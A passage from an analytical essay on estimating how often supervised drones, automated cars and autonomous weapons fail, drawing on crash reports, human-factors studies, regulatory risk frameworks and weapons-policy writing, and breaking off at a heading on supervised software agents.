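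The loss rate can't be calculated from the size of the fleet either. The Air Force had about 135 Reapers in mid-May, less than half as many as in fiscal 2022 (Stassis, 2026, *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest*). Accidents and combat explain only part of this decline, because the Air Force also retires Reapers. Counting every missing aircraft as a failure would badly overstate how often crews lose them.

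### An engine that nobody could restart

On August 31, 2025, a Reaper was returning to base after about 19 hours flying over US Central Command's region, which includes the Middle East, when its engine stopped. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the crash, signed in August 2026, concluded that a wire inside the fuel control unit had rubbed against the casing. This probably sent a stray voltage to a valve, which closed and starved the engine of fuel. Nobody could examine the wreckage, but the manufacturer, General Atomics, reproduced the fuel readings in its laboratory by suddenly closing the same valve.

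The aircraft tried to restart itself within seconds and again nearly six minutes later. The crew then tried a manual restart, and a second one that their checklist didn't require. When the restarts failed, they looked for flat ground away from people and changed the landing site several times as they got a better view. They lost the link below 2,000 feet, but the aircraft came down near the spot they had chosen. Its landing gear collapsed, and US forces destroyed what was left. The Air Force lost $23.6 million, and nobody was hurt.

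This crew noticed the failure, understood it, made sensible decisions and acted in time, but the aircraft was still a total loss. No supervisor could have reopened the valve, so *q* was 1 for this fault. A Class A rate includes many such cases, so it doesn't measure how well crews supervise. This crew's choice of landing site may have mattered to people on the ground, but a count of mishaps doesn't reflect that.

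People could have intervened earlier. This was the aircraft's first flight since its engine was replaced. Most aircraft types need a check flight after an engine replacement, but the Reaper doesn't. The engine company's standard inspection leaves the top cover of the fuel control unit in place, so inspectors wouldn't see a damaged wire underneath. Changing the inspection looks more useful than requiring a check flight, because the engine ran normally for more than 18 hours and a short flight would probably have found nothing.

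### A crew busy with a checklist

When another Reaper crashed in Nevada on June 7, 2016, by contrast, the aircraft was working properly and the crew was confused. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes the sequence of events almost second by second.

The mission crew took over from the airfield crew with the aircraft holding at 8,500 feet, not knowing that its minimum altitude was set to 9,000 feet. After 68 seconds, while working through the handover checklist, they unknowingly activated the setting, and the autopilot began to climb. The sensor operator told the pilot about the climb. The pilot thought something had malfunctioned and stopped it with a command called "landing configuration". This switched off both the autopilot and the automatic protection against stalling, where a wing loses lift because the aircraft is flying too slowly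 or with its nose too high.

The pilot reduced power to descend and went back to the checklist with the nose still pointing up. As the aircraft slowed, the pilot missed the gauges and the audible and visual stall warnings. When the sensor operator pointed out the stall, the pilot added power instead of following the recovery procedure, and the aircraft spiralled into the ground. It crashed 61 to 88 seconds after the climb began, depending on which of the Air Force's two impact times is used.

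The autopilot had followed its settings, and a climb of 500 feet would have been harmless. The pilot's override caused the crash, so this loss belongs under *h*. A critic could fairly argue that the aircraft's design made the mistake easy, because one command removed two protections and the crew could activate a setting without knowing it was there.

The second crew member noticed both problems before the pilot did. This was better than one might expect from the mathematics of dependent supervisors, but it didn't save the aircraft because only the pilot could act on the warnings. The airfield crew was still monitoring the flight but had no control of the aircraft. The two crews had discussed the handover by telephone, but no rule required either to mention the minimum altitude.

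Jaussi and Hoffmann use this crash to show that a pilot on the ground lacks physical cues. Pilots on board learn to sense an approaching stall from the aircraft's movement, the sound of the air and the vibration of the engine. A Reaper's pilot has only screens and alarms, and has to notice them while reading something else.

### Human error or equipment

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Robert Nullmeyer, a research psychologist who assisted the Air Force Research Laboratory, attributed 83% of recent Predator mishaps to human error. The main problems were gaps in skill and knowledge, fixation on one thing, and poor crew coordination. He said equipment had been the primary factor in the data for 1997 to 2006.

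Other researchers have found very different percentages. Jaussi and Hoffmann summarise reviews by Williams (2004), by Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable (2006), by Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), and by Giese, Carr and Chahl (2013).

| Review | Events | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Predator Class A mishaps, December 1999 to December 2003 | Any human-factors cause | 67% |
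| Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable | Mishaps over ten years to 2003, mostly Predators | Any human-factors cause | 79% |
| Tvaryanas and Thompson | 54 Predator mishaps and 41 near misses, fiscal 1997 to 2005 | A failure by the crew | 51% |
| Giese, Carr and Chahl | 52 Predator and Reaper Class A mishaps, 2004 to 2012 | Human error | 42% |
| Giese, Carr and Chahl | The same 52 | Operator error as the main cause | 25% |

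Much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers asked. Most of them used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts human contributions into four levels. The lowest level covers the crew's actions, and the others cover their working conditions, their supervisors and the organisation as a whole. A mishap can have causes at several levels and involve a broken part as well, so the percentages for different causes can add up to more than 100%. In Williams's review, human factors contributed to 67% of mishaps, the aircraft to 42% and maintenance to 17%, a total of 126%.

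The classification of the 2025 engine failure depends on what a researcher counts. The investigators named a chafed wire as the cause, but they also recorded three human factors: an automated system that created a hazard, inadequate planning or briefing, and unclear or inadequate guidance. A researcher who counts any human factor would classify the crash as human-related. One looking for the main cause would classify it as mechanical, and one looking for crew errors wouldn't count it.

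Investigators don't apply the system evenly, either. They assigned three human-factors codes to an accident in which a wire failed without warning. The board that studied the 2013 lightning strike found no human factors, even though people had deliberately kept the Predator near a storm for longer. Jaussi and Hoffmann accept the board's finding, but suggest that a crew in no physical danger might take such a risk more readily.

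The choice of period matters too, because the human share of mishaps can rise even when people make no more mistakes than before. Suppose a fleet has 20 equipment failures and 10 human errors in its first 100,000 hours. Engineers then fix the worst parts, and the next 100,000 hours bring 2 equipment failures and 10 human errors. The human share has risen from 33% to 83%. This effect could partly explain Nullmeyer's shift. But according to the magazine, the Predator's mishap rate was rising at the time, mostly because of human error, and better equipment can't explain a rising rate.

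Equipment failures also come in batches. Starter-generator failures brought down one Reaper on December 11, 2014 and another the next day, and Air & Space Forces Magazine later reported a third. In December 2024, another Reaper lost thrust over the Mediterranean when the coupling between its engine and propeller failed. The manufacturer suspected a ring with a history of excessive wear, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Mishap*. A review that covers such a batch will find more mechanical causes than one that ends a month earlier.

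Some of the samples are also tiny. Williams's percentages correspond to whole numbers of mishaps only if there were 12 cases, 8 of them involving human factors. The 95% confidence interval for that share is about 35% to 90%, which includes nearly every figure in the table.

The reviews' findings therefore differ less than their headline numbers do. People contributed to most of these mishaps, and the crew's own mistakes were the main cause in perhaps a quarter to a half. None of the percentages estimates *q*, because they all leave out the faults that crews corrected. Tvaryanas and Thompson's count of near misses comes closest, but the 41 reported in nine years can't be more than a fraction of the real number.

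### One person and several drones

Researchers have used simulators to find out how many drones one person can supervise. Their results depend on how much of the flying the software does.

Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) had 36 licensed pilots fly one or two simulated drones. The pilots had to steer each drone along its route, search the ground for targets and watch the gauges for failures. An autopilot helped them steer and improved their search for targets, because it freed their attention. Spoken alerts helped them catch failures and fly the route. When the pilots did everything by hand, the tasks interfered with one another, even with only one or two drones.

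Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) tested supervision more directly. Twelve people managed one, two or four simulated drones with a decision aid that was always right for half the people and right 95% of the time for the others. The experimenters measured how often people noticed wrong advice. People who had to approve each action had some clear advantages over both those who worked by hand and those whose software acted unless they objected. This supports requiring approval over letting software act unless someone objects, at least for a handful of drones. With dozens, requests for approval would arrive faster than anyone could consider them.

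Cummings and Guerlain (2007) asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise up to 16 missiles in flight, redirecting them to new targets while handling other tasks. People performed about equally well with 8 and 12 missiles, but with 16 they did worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Performance declined once people were busy more than about 70% of the time. A company could use this threshold to decide how many drones to assign each person, but the missiles largely flew themselves, so 12 isn't a safe number for drones that need more help.

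Too little work is also a problem. In a four-hour simulation by Cummings and colleagues (2013), people supervised several unmanned vehicles that needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and they were distracted for almost half of the time. The second-best performer was distracted for nearly a third of the session but scored only 1% below the best, because he kept returning to the screen at regular intervals. Checking at intervals works when the vehicles signal that they need input and can wait for it, but it is much less effective for a fault that lasts 30 seconds and triggers no alert.

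Missed faults of that kind increase quickly with the number of drones. An operator who checks six drones in turn, for five seconds each, returns to each one every 30 seconds, which is soon enough to catch every fault. With 12 drones, the operator returns to each one every 60 seconds and misses half of the faults.

| Drones per operator | Faults per 1,000 hours of watching, at one per 1,000 flight hours | Miss probability *q* | Faults missed |
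|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0% | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 50% | 6 |
| 24 | 24 | 75% | 18 |

Going from 12 drones to 24 triples the number of missed faults, because there are twice as many faults and the operator misses a larger share of them. Real operators also tire and sometimes overlook visible faults, so they would miss more in every row. Good alerts would reduce the misses in every row, but the result would then depend on how many faults the alerts detect.

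These experiments give useful comparisons but poor estimates of *q* for working crews, for the reasons that apply to other laboratory studies.

### What regulators assume about small drones

Many aviation authorities, including those in Europe, assess riskier flights by small drones with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from an international group of regulators called JARUS. The operator estimates how many people the drone could hit if it fell and how likely it is to meet other aircraft in flight. These two estimates determine the flight's level, from SAIL I to SAIL VI. At each higher level, the operator must provide stronger evidence that it can keep the flight under control.

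The levels are based on the expected number of deaths on the ground per flight hour, which is the rate at which operators lose control multiplied by the average number of people an uncontrolled drone kills. SORA's target is to keep this below about one death per million flight hours.

| Level | Assumed maximum rate of losing control |
|---|---|
| SAIL I | 1 in 10 flight hours |
| SAIL II | 1 in 100 |
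| SAIL III | 1 in 1,000 |
| SAIL IV | 1 in 10,000 |
| SAIL V | 1 in 100,000 |
| SAIL VI | 1 in 1,000,000 |

At SAIL II, for example, an operator may lose control once in 100 hours, so to meet the target it must fly where a loss of control would kill someone only once in 10,000 times.

Some operators report losing control a hundred times less often than SORA assumes for their flights. The two figures don't strictly conflict, because SORA sets a ceiling for a whole level and doesn't predict what a good operator will achieve. The operators complain that regulators demand safeguards against losses of control that rarely happen. If they are right, SORA keeps useful drones on the ground for little benefit.

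This argument depends on complete records. Suppose an operator reports one loss of control per 10,000 hours, and a regulator allows flights where one in 100 uncontrolled drones would kill someone. The expected toll is one death per million hours, which is the regulator's target. If the operator had recorded only one loss in ten, the true toll would be ten times higher.

Under-reporting could explain the whole gap only if operators left out 99 of every 100 losses. A company is unlikely to overlook that many wrecked drones. It could more easily leave out a drone that strayed off its route for a minute and came back, even though SORA counts some events that end well by luck as losses of control. Operators with poor records also have less reason to publish them, so the published rates probably come from companies with better-than-average records.

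Official accident reports don't cover every drone failure. In the United States, Part 107, the main rule for small drones, requires a report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) only if someone is seriously injured or loses consciousness, or if damage to property other than the drone exceeds $500. An operator doesn't have to report a drone that falls into an empty field, even if the same failure over a street would have killed someone.

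Small operators rarely fly enough to prove a low loss rate. Showing a rate below one loss in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours without a loss. An operator with no losses in 2,000 hours has shown only that its rate is probably below one in 670 hours, which is good enough for SAIL II but not for SAIL III.

### US rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight

Part 107 requires that the pilot or an observer be able to watch the drone throughout the flight, without binoculars, and know where it is and which way it is heading. One person may not fly or observe more than one drone at a time. A company needs a waiver from the FAA to fly beyond the pilot's sight or to give one pilot several drones, and it has to show that it can do so safely. Delivery companies that operate as airlines need other approvals and exemptions.

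In August 2025 the FAA proposed a separate set of rules, Part 108, to make such flights routine. The proposal would split the supervisor's job between an operations supervisor, responsible for the overall safety of the company's flights, and flight coordinators, who would oversee the drones in the air and step in when necessary. Neither would need a pilot's licence. The drones would fly themselves, and coordinators would only give them simple commands.

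Giving coordinators only a map and a "land" button would have prevented the kind of mistake that crashed the Reaper in Nevada, where the pilot took manual control and then stopped watching the aircraft. But coordinators could do little about a fault that the software can't handle, so the drone's own fault rate would matter more than their skill. They could end a flight that was going wrong, but unlike the crew of the failing Reaper in 2025, they couldn't choose a safer place to come down.

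## Estimating drone and weapon failures from road data

Crashes are recorded much more thoroughly for cars than for drones or weapons, but car data may be a poor guide to how often a supervised drone will fail. By mid-January 2026, Tesla's monitored robotaxis had crashed about once every 57,000 miles. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, that is one crash every 2,850 hours, or 35 per 100,000 hours. An older figure for US Air Force drones is 3.8 serious mishaps per 100,000 hours, so the cars seem to fail about nine times as often.

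That ratio means very little, because it depends on whether failures are counted per hour or per mile and on the assumed speed of the cars. At 200 mph, a drone with 3.8 mishaps per 100,000 hours flies about 5.3 million miles between mishaps, so per mile it looks 92 times as safe as the robotaxis. If the robotaxis averaged 10 mph, they would have had only half as many crashes per hour.

The bigger problem is that the two counts cover different events. The robotaxi count includes bumps at 1 or 2 mph, while the drone count includes only Class A mishaps, the most serious kind. Leaving out minor crashes quickly lowers the robotaxi rate.

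| Crashes counted | Miles per crash | Crashes per 100,000 hours at 20 mph | Compared with 3.8 drone mishaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes of monitored robotaxis | 57,000 | 35 | 9 times as many |
| Only those worth reporting to the police | 259,000 | 7.7 | Twice as many |
| Airbag crashes of customers' Teslas with the software on | 5 million | 0.4 | A tenth as many |

The second row assumes that 22% of the robotaxi crashes were reportable, the share IIHS found across Level 4 fleets. The third row covers different cars, supervised by customers. They drive mostly on highways, but even at an average of 40 mph they would have only 0.8 airbag crashes per 100,000 hours. By choosing what to count, an analyst could make supervised cars appear to fail nine times as often as drones or several times less often.

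### Which parts of the failure rate carry over

A more careful analyst would ask separately whether the machine fault rate *a*, the miss probability *q*, the supervisor-caused failures *h* and the severity of a failure carry over from cars to drones and weapons. Whether each one does depends on how the jobs differ.

| Condition | Level 2 car | Drone on autopilot | Air-defence weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
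| Time to react | Often a few seconds | Minutes at height, seconds near the ground | A minute or less |
| Obstacles | Many, and close | Few, except near the ground | Friendly and civilian aircraft among the targets |
| Safe state | Stop | Hover or land, if it can | Hold fire, unless the threat is real |
| Signal delay | None | Half a second or more by satellite | Little, if the crew is on site |
| Training | A driving licence | From a short course to military flight training | Military training |
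| Length of watch | One trip | Often hours | Hours, with very few engagements |
| Other work | None required | Cameras, radio, checklists, sometimes other drones | Following many aircraft at once |
| Hostile interference | Rare | Jamming and attack in wartime | Expected |

The machine fault rate is the hardest to carry over from cars to drones. A car's software has to predict what cyclists, parked vans and pedestrians will do as it passes within a few feet of them in a city. A drone in cruise meets almost nothing, so its software makes far fewer difficult decisions per hour. But a stopped engine can destroy an aircraft, while it usually leaves a car at the roadside, so the same fault can count towards *a* for a drone and not for a car.

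It also matters whether the machine has a safe state, meaning a harmless action it can take when the right one is uncertain. A car can usually stop. A small drone with several rotors can hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying. An air-defence weapon can hold its fire when a target is unidentified, but that is disastrous if the target is an incoming missile. Its designers therefore have to balance the risk of shooting down an airliner against the risk of letting a missile through.

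The psychological findings about *q* carry over from roads to drones better than the measured values do. People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, whether they are watching a radar screen, a simulated engine or a road, so it is reasonable to expect the same of drone operators. A drone operator with a clear alarm and two minutes to respond could easily have a lower *q* than any driver, but the same operator could have a *q* close to 1 if the video froze when the drone was just above a runway.

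Differences in training and workload also make it hard to apply road failure rates to drones and weapons. A military crew can rehearse emergencies that most drivers never practise, but experienced people become complacent too. More automation doesn't necessarily reduce the crew's workload. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), cites aerospace research in which greater autonomy sometimes added substantially to the operator's mental workload.

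The value of *h* depends on the controls. A driver can press the wrong pedal, a Reaper pilot can switch off the stall protection, and a missile crew can ready its launchers without realising that they will then fire. The rate of one mistake can't be estimated from the rate of another. But every system needs to be checked for such mistakes, by listing each command that can do harm and asking how easily someone could give it by accident.

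Road data can't be used to estimate how severe drone or weapon failures will be without a model of who is nearby. A car that leaves the road hits whatever is beside it, while a falling drone usually lands where nobody is standing. A weapon's error is more likely to kill because weapons are designed to kill.

Hostile interference can affect when faults occur as well as the size of *a*. Road statistics treat faults as more or less random, but an enemy who discovers what triggers a fault can trigger it on purpose. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) lists hacking, false signals and "behavioral hacking", or exploiting a system's predictable reactions. Suppose a weapon has one fault per 10,000 hours in peacetime tests because the triggering signal almost never occurs by chance. If an enemy broadcasts that signal every day, the test result won't predict the weapon's fault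 rate in war.

Identical machines also share their flaws. Scharre describes how eight F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the International Date Line, because of a software error that testing had missed. An analyst who treated these as eight independent failures would badly misjudge the risk. The record would have contained no such failures before the flight and eight just after it, all from that one error.

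### Cummings's case from self-driving cars

Militaries rarely disclose how their AI performs, but US law requires companies to report crashes of automated cars. Computer vision is central both to those cars and to the autonomous weapons that armed forces want. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Mary Cummings (2026), an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, therefore uses the crashes to predict how such weapons will fail. She sorts California's self-driving crashes of 2023 into four categories. The last column of the table gives a possible weapon failure for each category.

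| Category | Share of crashes | Example on the road | Possible counterpart in a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible false detections | 50% | A car brakes hard for nothing and the driver behind hits it | It fires at a target that isn't there |
| Unexpected actions by others | 33% | Another car knocks a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path | A friendly vehicle moves in a way the software didn't predict |
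| Missed detections | 10% | A car hits a pole or a gate | It overlooks a civilian beside the target |
| Planning mistakes | 7% | A car crashes with a cyclist whose movement it failed to allow for | It identifies the target correctly but attacks at the wrong moment |

Cummings's best example of the second category is a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her, failed to detect that she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over to the curb. Cummings points out that the car had predicted a collision at least seven seconds earlier and sped up anyway. Pulling over is normally a safe response to a crash, so the case also shows that reaching a safe state depends on the machine assessing its situation correctly.

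According to Cummings, designers had anticipated only the missed detections and planning mistakes, which together make up 17% of the crashes. The other problems emerged once the cars were on public roads. She concludes that simulation alone won't reveal how AI weapons fail, and wants governments to build physical test ranges and agree on common test methods. She doesn't support a ban, because the same AI has too many civilian uses.

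This is a good argument about *kinds* of failure. False detections have already happened in weapons. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet while responding to a missile that didn't exist. That system predates the neural networks Cummings is worried about, so the problem is broader than modern AI. A test team that used her four categories as a checklist would probably find faults it would otherwise miss.

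The 50% figure is less reliable. Cummings infers false detections from crashes in which another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, so she calls them "possible". She compares the 50% with about 30% for human drivers, but a car can have a high share of rear-end crashes because it avoids other kinds.

Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and another vehicle rear-ends them in 30 of those. In the IIHS comparison, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often. Over the same distance, Waymo's cars would have 32 crashes, and 18 of them would be rear-endings. Rear-endings would make up 56% of their crashes, even though other vehicles rear-ended them less often than they rear-ended human drivers. The two sources count crashes differently, so this is only an illustration. False braking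 happens, and NHTSA has investigated it in Teslas, but measuring how often it causes crashes requires each car's sensor records.

These shares also can't be converted into failure rates, because they add up to 100% whether the cars crash once every thousand miles or once every million. If engineers eliminated false detections, unexpected actions would rise from 33% to 66% of crashes even though the number of crashes they caused stayed the same. The mix would be different in war anyway, because missiles don't have traffic following closely behind them and the enemy deliberately acts in unexpected ways. Cummings says that weapons will have similar reliability problems, but she doesn't give a failure rate for them, and her 50% figure for false detections is not the chance that a weapon will see a false target.

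(Cummings also argues against generative AI in weapons. Much of her evidence there comes from tests of GPT-4 and other models that newer ones have since overtaken, so it is a poor guide to current systems.)

### Is all self-driving human-assisted?

Cummings also claims that no company operates an actual self-driving car, because "currently all self-driving is human-assisted driving". This would change how to read robotaxi crash rates, since in her account every company needs significant oversight from remote operators who interpret the scene for the car, give it commands or drive it themselves.

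Taken literally, this fits what Waymo and Tesla have disclosed about their remote staff. But help on request is different from supervision. A Waymo car that requests help to find out whether a lane is closed can wait for an answer, but one that turns into a cyclist's path without detecting the danger sends no request, and the crash is over before an adviser could look at the video. For such sudden faults, *q* is close to 1, so a driverless car's crashes are reasonable evidence about *a*.

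Whether the oversight is "significant" depends on how often the cars ask for help and how often the answer prevents a crash. If advisers mostly free cars that have already stopped, removing them would cause traffic jams and some added danger from cars stuck in live lanes. But if they regularly reject dangerous plans, removing them could cause many more crashes. Companies could settle this by publishing the number of requests and what the car would have done in each case without an answer.

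The IIHS result shows that Waymo's cars and their remote staff together have fewer crashes than human drivers. It doesn't show how the software would perform alone, so crediting it with the whole 68% reduction assumes that the staff contribute nothing to safety. But Cummings goes too far in concluding that any claim that AI drives better than people must be false because people are helping. Their help doesn't prove that the software is worse than a human driver, since a car can get help with directions and still avoid pedestrians on its own.

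For weapons, the more important difference is that a car can stop and wait two minutes for human advice, but a missile a few seconds from its target can't. Cummings argues that weapons move too fast for meaningful human oversight. She therefore wants people to exercise their judgement beforehand, through "meaningful human certification" of military AI. But certifying a low failure rate could take thousands of realistic trials, which might have to be repeated after a major software update.

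### Delivery drones compared with vans

Road data can be more useful as a benchmark for acceptable risk than as a source for a drone's failure rate. *Are Drones Safer than Vans?* (Oakey, Pilko and colleagues, 2022) uses them this way to compare the risks of carrying medical samples by drone and by van from seven nearby surgeries and hospitals to Southampton General Hospital in southern England. The van estimates use British government data on deaths and distances for each type of road.

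They had to model the risk from the drones because there was little data on actual failures. They multiplied the probabilities that the drone loses control, that it then hits someone on the ground, and that the impact kills them. The drone in their model weighs 50 kg, has a five-metre wingspan and flies at 120 metres. They assumed that it loses control once every 200 flight-hours (0.005 times per hour), a figure they took from earlier literature and not from tests of this drone.

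They also varied the route. A direct flight is short but may pass over the city centre, while a cautious one goes around crowded areas.

| Journey to the hospital from | Drone, direct | Drone, most cautious | Van | All motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackthorn Health Centre | 1,237 | 346 | 61 | 287 |
| Boyatt Wood Surgery | 450 | 486 | 38 | 159 |
| Lymington Hospital | 680 | 278 | 149 | 603 |
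| Average of all seven | 894 | 337 | 96 | 394 |

The figures are expected deaths per billion one-way trips. Even on the most cautious routes, drones would cause between 1.87 times as many deaths as vans (from Lymington) and 12.73 times as many (from Boyatt Wood). The study's headline uses the second figure as a maximum, but a direct flight from Blackthorn would cause about 20 times as many deaths as a van. The most cautious flights are slightly safer on average than the same journeys by a typical motor vehicle, so the result depends on what the drone replaces.

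The assumed failure rate matters more than anything else in the model. Expected deaths are proportional to it, so the rate at which drones and vans are equally safe is easy to work out:

break-even rate = 0.005 × van deaths / drone deaths

For direct flights, this gives 0.005 × 96 / 894, or about one loss of control every 1,900 hours. For the most cautious flights, it is about one every 700 hours. A drone that just met SORA's assumed ceiling for SAIL III, one loss in 1,000 hours, would therefore be safer than a van on the cautious routes and more dangerous on the direct ones. Drones flown by the operators who report far fewer losses than SORA assumes could be safer than vans on both, if those operators' records are complete and their drones do no more damage than this one when they fall.

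Proving such a rate takes many hours of flying. Oakey and colleagues mention that Amazon planned 7,000 test flights for its delivery drone in 2022. If each lasted 10 minutes, they would total about 1,170 hours. Even with no failures, that would show only that the drone loses control less than once every 390 hours, which isn't enough to establish that it is safer than a van. For direct flights, establishing that would take about 5,600 hours without a loss of control.

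Cautious routes also remove much of the time saving that makes drones attractive. The most cautious ones were on average 3.7 times as long as a straight line. Between two points 10 km apart, a drone would take nearly 18 minutes on such a route and under 5 minutes flying straight, while a van averaging 50 km/h would take about 15 minutes. The drone also carries only one standard medical container at a time, so delivering two takes three flights, including the return trip between deliveries. This triples the drone's risk, while the van's risk stays the same.

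The model leaves out mid-air collisions and airspace restrictions, and it assumes midday flights in a light wind. The road figures are also puzzling. The study gives an average of 18 deaths per billion kilometres for vans, but its results for the seven trips imply only 4 to 6, even though most of those trips rely on minor roads, which it finds more dangerous than motorways. If the van risk is wrong, the break-even rate changes in proportion. The method is still sound, and a regulator could apply it to local roads using a measured failure rate.

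People might also reject the risk even if the total is low. Road users choose to travel, while people under a flight path have no say. Someone could therefore reasonably want drones to be much safer than vans. Halving the death rate would require halving the rate of lost control.

### A human who limits the damage

Scharre asks how much damage a failing weapon can do before someone stops it, rather than how often a person prevents the first failure. He calls this the weapon's "damage potential". It depends on what the weapon carries, how fast it fires, how far it can travel and how long people take to correct it.

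He compares four ways to attack enemy radars, two of them hypothetical, and supposes that all four use the same faulty software, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | What a person decides | Damage if the software is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile with about four and a half minutes of flight | Fires it at a known or likely radar | One wrong target, close to the intended one |
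| Harpy, which searches for over two and a half hours | Sends it to an area where radars are likely | One wrong target, anywhere in a wide area |
| Drone that asks for approval | Approves each target | Usually one missile before the operator notices and stops |
| Drone that attacks by itself | Sends it on patrol | Several wrong targets, until it runs out of missiles |

The software's fault rate could be the same in all four. A system failure rate *f* based only on whether a mission went wrong would therefore miss most of the difference between the last two. Scharre accepts that people in the loop will still make fatal errors, as Patriot crews did in 2003. But he argues that those crews regained control after each shooting and prevented many more.

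He also thinks people provide variety. Thousands of copies of one program can make exactly the same mistake at the same moment, which thousands of soldiers are unlikely to do. This advantage is real but easy to exaggerate, because crews with the same training who see the same false track on the same kind of screen may well make the same decision.

In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve more than five and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm. Scharre uses the case to show that a person can use knowledge that nobody thought to program into the system. But Petrov had minutes to think, and one case can't show how often people will do what he did.

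Many defensive weapons allow much less time. Scharre concedes that at least 30 countries have systems that can fire without waiting for approval, because rockets and missiles may arrive too fast or in numbers too great for people to authorise each shot. He compares this to chess, where a person working with a computer could once beat either alone, but in games with only 30 to 60 seconds to move, the person added nothing and could introduce errors.

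The protection has limits. Suppose a battery with 16 missiles starts firing at friendly aircraft, and its crew needs 25 seconds to realise this and stop it.

| Time between shots | Missiles fired with nobody watching | Missiles fired before the crew stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 16 | 1 |
| 10 seconds | 16 | 3 |
| 1 second | 16 | 16 |

At one shot a minute, the crew prevents all but the first of the 16 launches, but at one shot a second it prevents none. Requiring a person to approve each shot would restore the protection only if that person had enough information to refuse, and it could leave the base undefended against a real attack.

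UNIDIR warns that operators may not understand a complex system's surprising action soon enough to correct it, and that teams of people and machines aren't sufficient by themselves to prevent accidents. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 supports this warning. By Scharre's account, the operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open.

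UNIDIR adds that safety competes with other military aims. A commander might order radio silence to surprise the enemy, which would prevent an operator from watching the weapon or shutting it down. An enemy could also jam the link. Scharre sets out three ways to design an uncrewed vehicle for that situation:

- "Fail-safe" vehicles attack only targets that people have already approved.
- "Fail-dangerous" vehicles may also use limited force to defend themselves.
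- "Fail-deadly" vehicles may attack new targets that nobody has approved.

Only a weapon that stops attacking when it loses its link keeps a person's decision behind every attack. Scharre's case for human control is therefore convincing for weapons that fire slowly and have a reliable link, or that stop attacking when they lose it. For a weapon that empties its launchers in seconds, Cummings and UNIDIR have the better argument, and safety depends mostly on limits that people set before they switch it on.

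### A worked estimate for a delivery drone

An estimate of a supervised drone's failure rate can be defensible if the fault rate comes from drones and only the data on human supervision comes from other research. A company testing over empty land, unlike one testing on roads, can let the drone make mistakes without anyone correcting them. It may lose some aircraft, but it can count the faults directly.

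Suppose a company flies its drone for 5,000 hours this way, and the software makes 10 errors that end in a loss of control. The fault rate is then 2 per 1,000 hours, with a 95% interval of 0.96 to 3.7. These figures are invented. The rate that Oakey and colleagues took from the literature can't replace them, because it measures loss of control in operation, which corresponds to *f*, not *a*.

Values of *q* vary very widely across the monitoring studies, with 28% in Victor's test-track experiment and as much as 67% in Parasuraman's flight simulation. Good alarms and simple commands could bring *q* for a drone operator well below both figures, so the estimate uses 5% to 70%. For *h*, the estimate allows up to 0.2 losses of control per 1,000 hours, which is little more than a guess.

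| | Optimistic | Middle | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine faults per 1,000 hours (*a*) | 0.96 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Miss probability (*q*) | 5% | 30% | 70% |
| Supervisor-caused losses per 1,000 hours (*h*) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Losses of control per 1,000 hours (*f*) | 0.05 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Hours per loss of control | 21,000 | 1,400 | 360 |

The estimates of *f* differ by a factor of nearly 60. If this were the Southampton drone, it would be safer on average than a van on any of the routes in the optimistic case, and more dangerous on all of them in the pessimistic case. The range is somewhat too wide, because the worst values are unlikely to all occur together. But it also leaves out faults that the operator can't correct. If one of the 10 errors were uncorrectable, its *q* would be 1, and that fault alone would make the drone lose control about once every 5,000 hours.

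More test flights wouldn't narrow the range much, because the range for *q* spans a factor of 14 and the range for *a* less than 4. The company would learn more by planting harmless faults in its operators' displays. If the operators missed only 10 of 200, the upper limit for *q* would fall from 70% to 9%. As long as the planted faults resembled the real ones, the pessimistic case would improve from one loss in 360 hours to one in about 1,900, which is roughly the break-even point for direct flights.

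An estimate for a weapon would be much less reliable, because it is unclear what to divide the number of failures by. In the 2003 Iraq campaign, Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2 of 11 engagements, or 18%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 52%. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the rate can also be given as one shootdown per 20,500 flights. The expected number of shootdowns in another war would rise with the number of enemy missiles under the first rate, and with the number of friendly aircraft under the second. Both rates also reflect equipment and training that the US Army has since changed.

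### Supervised software agents

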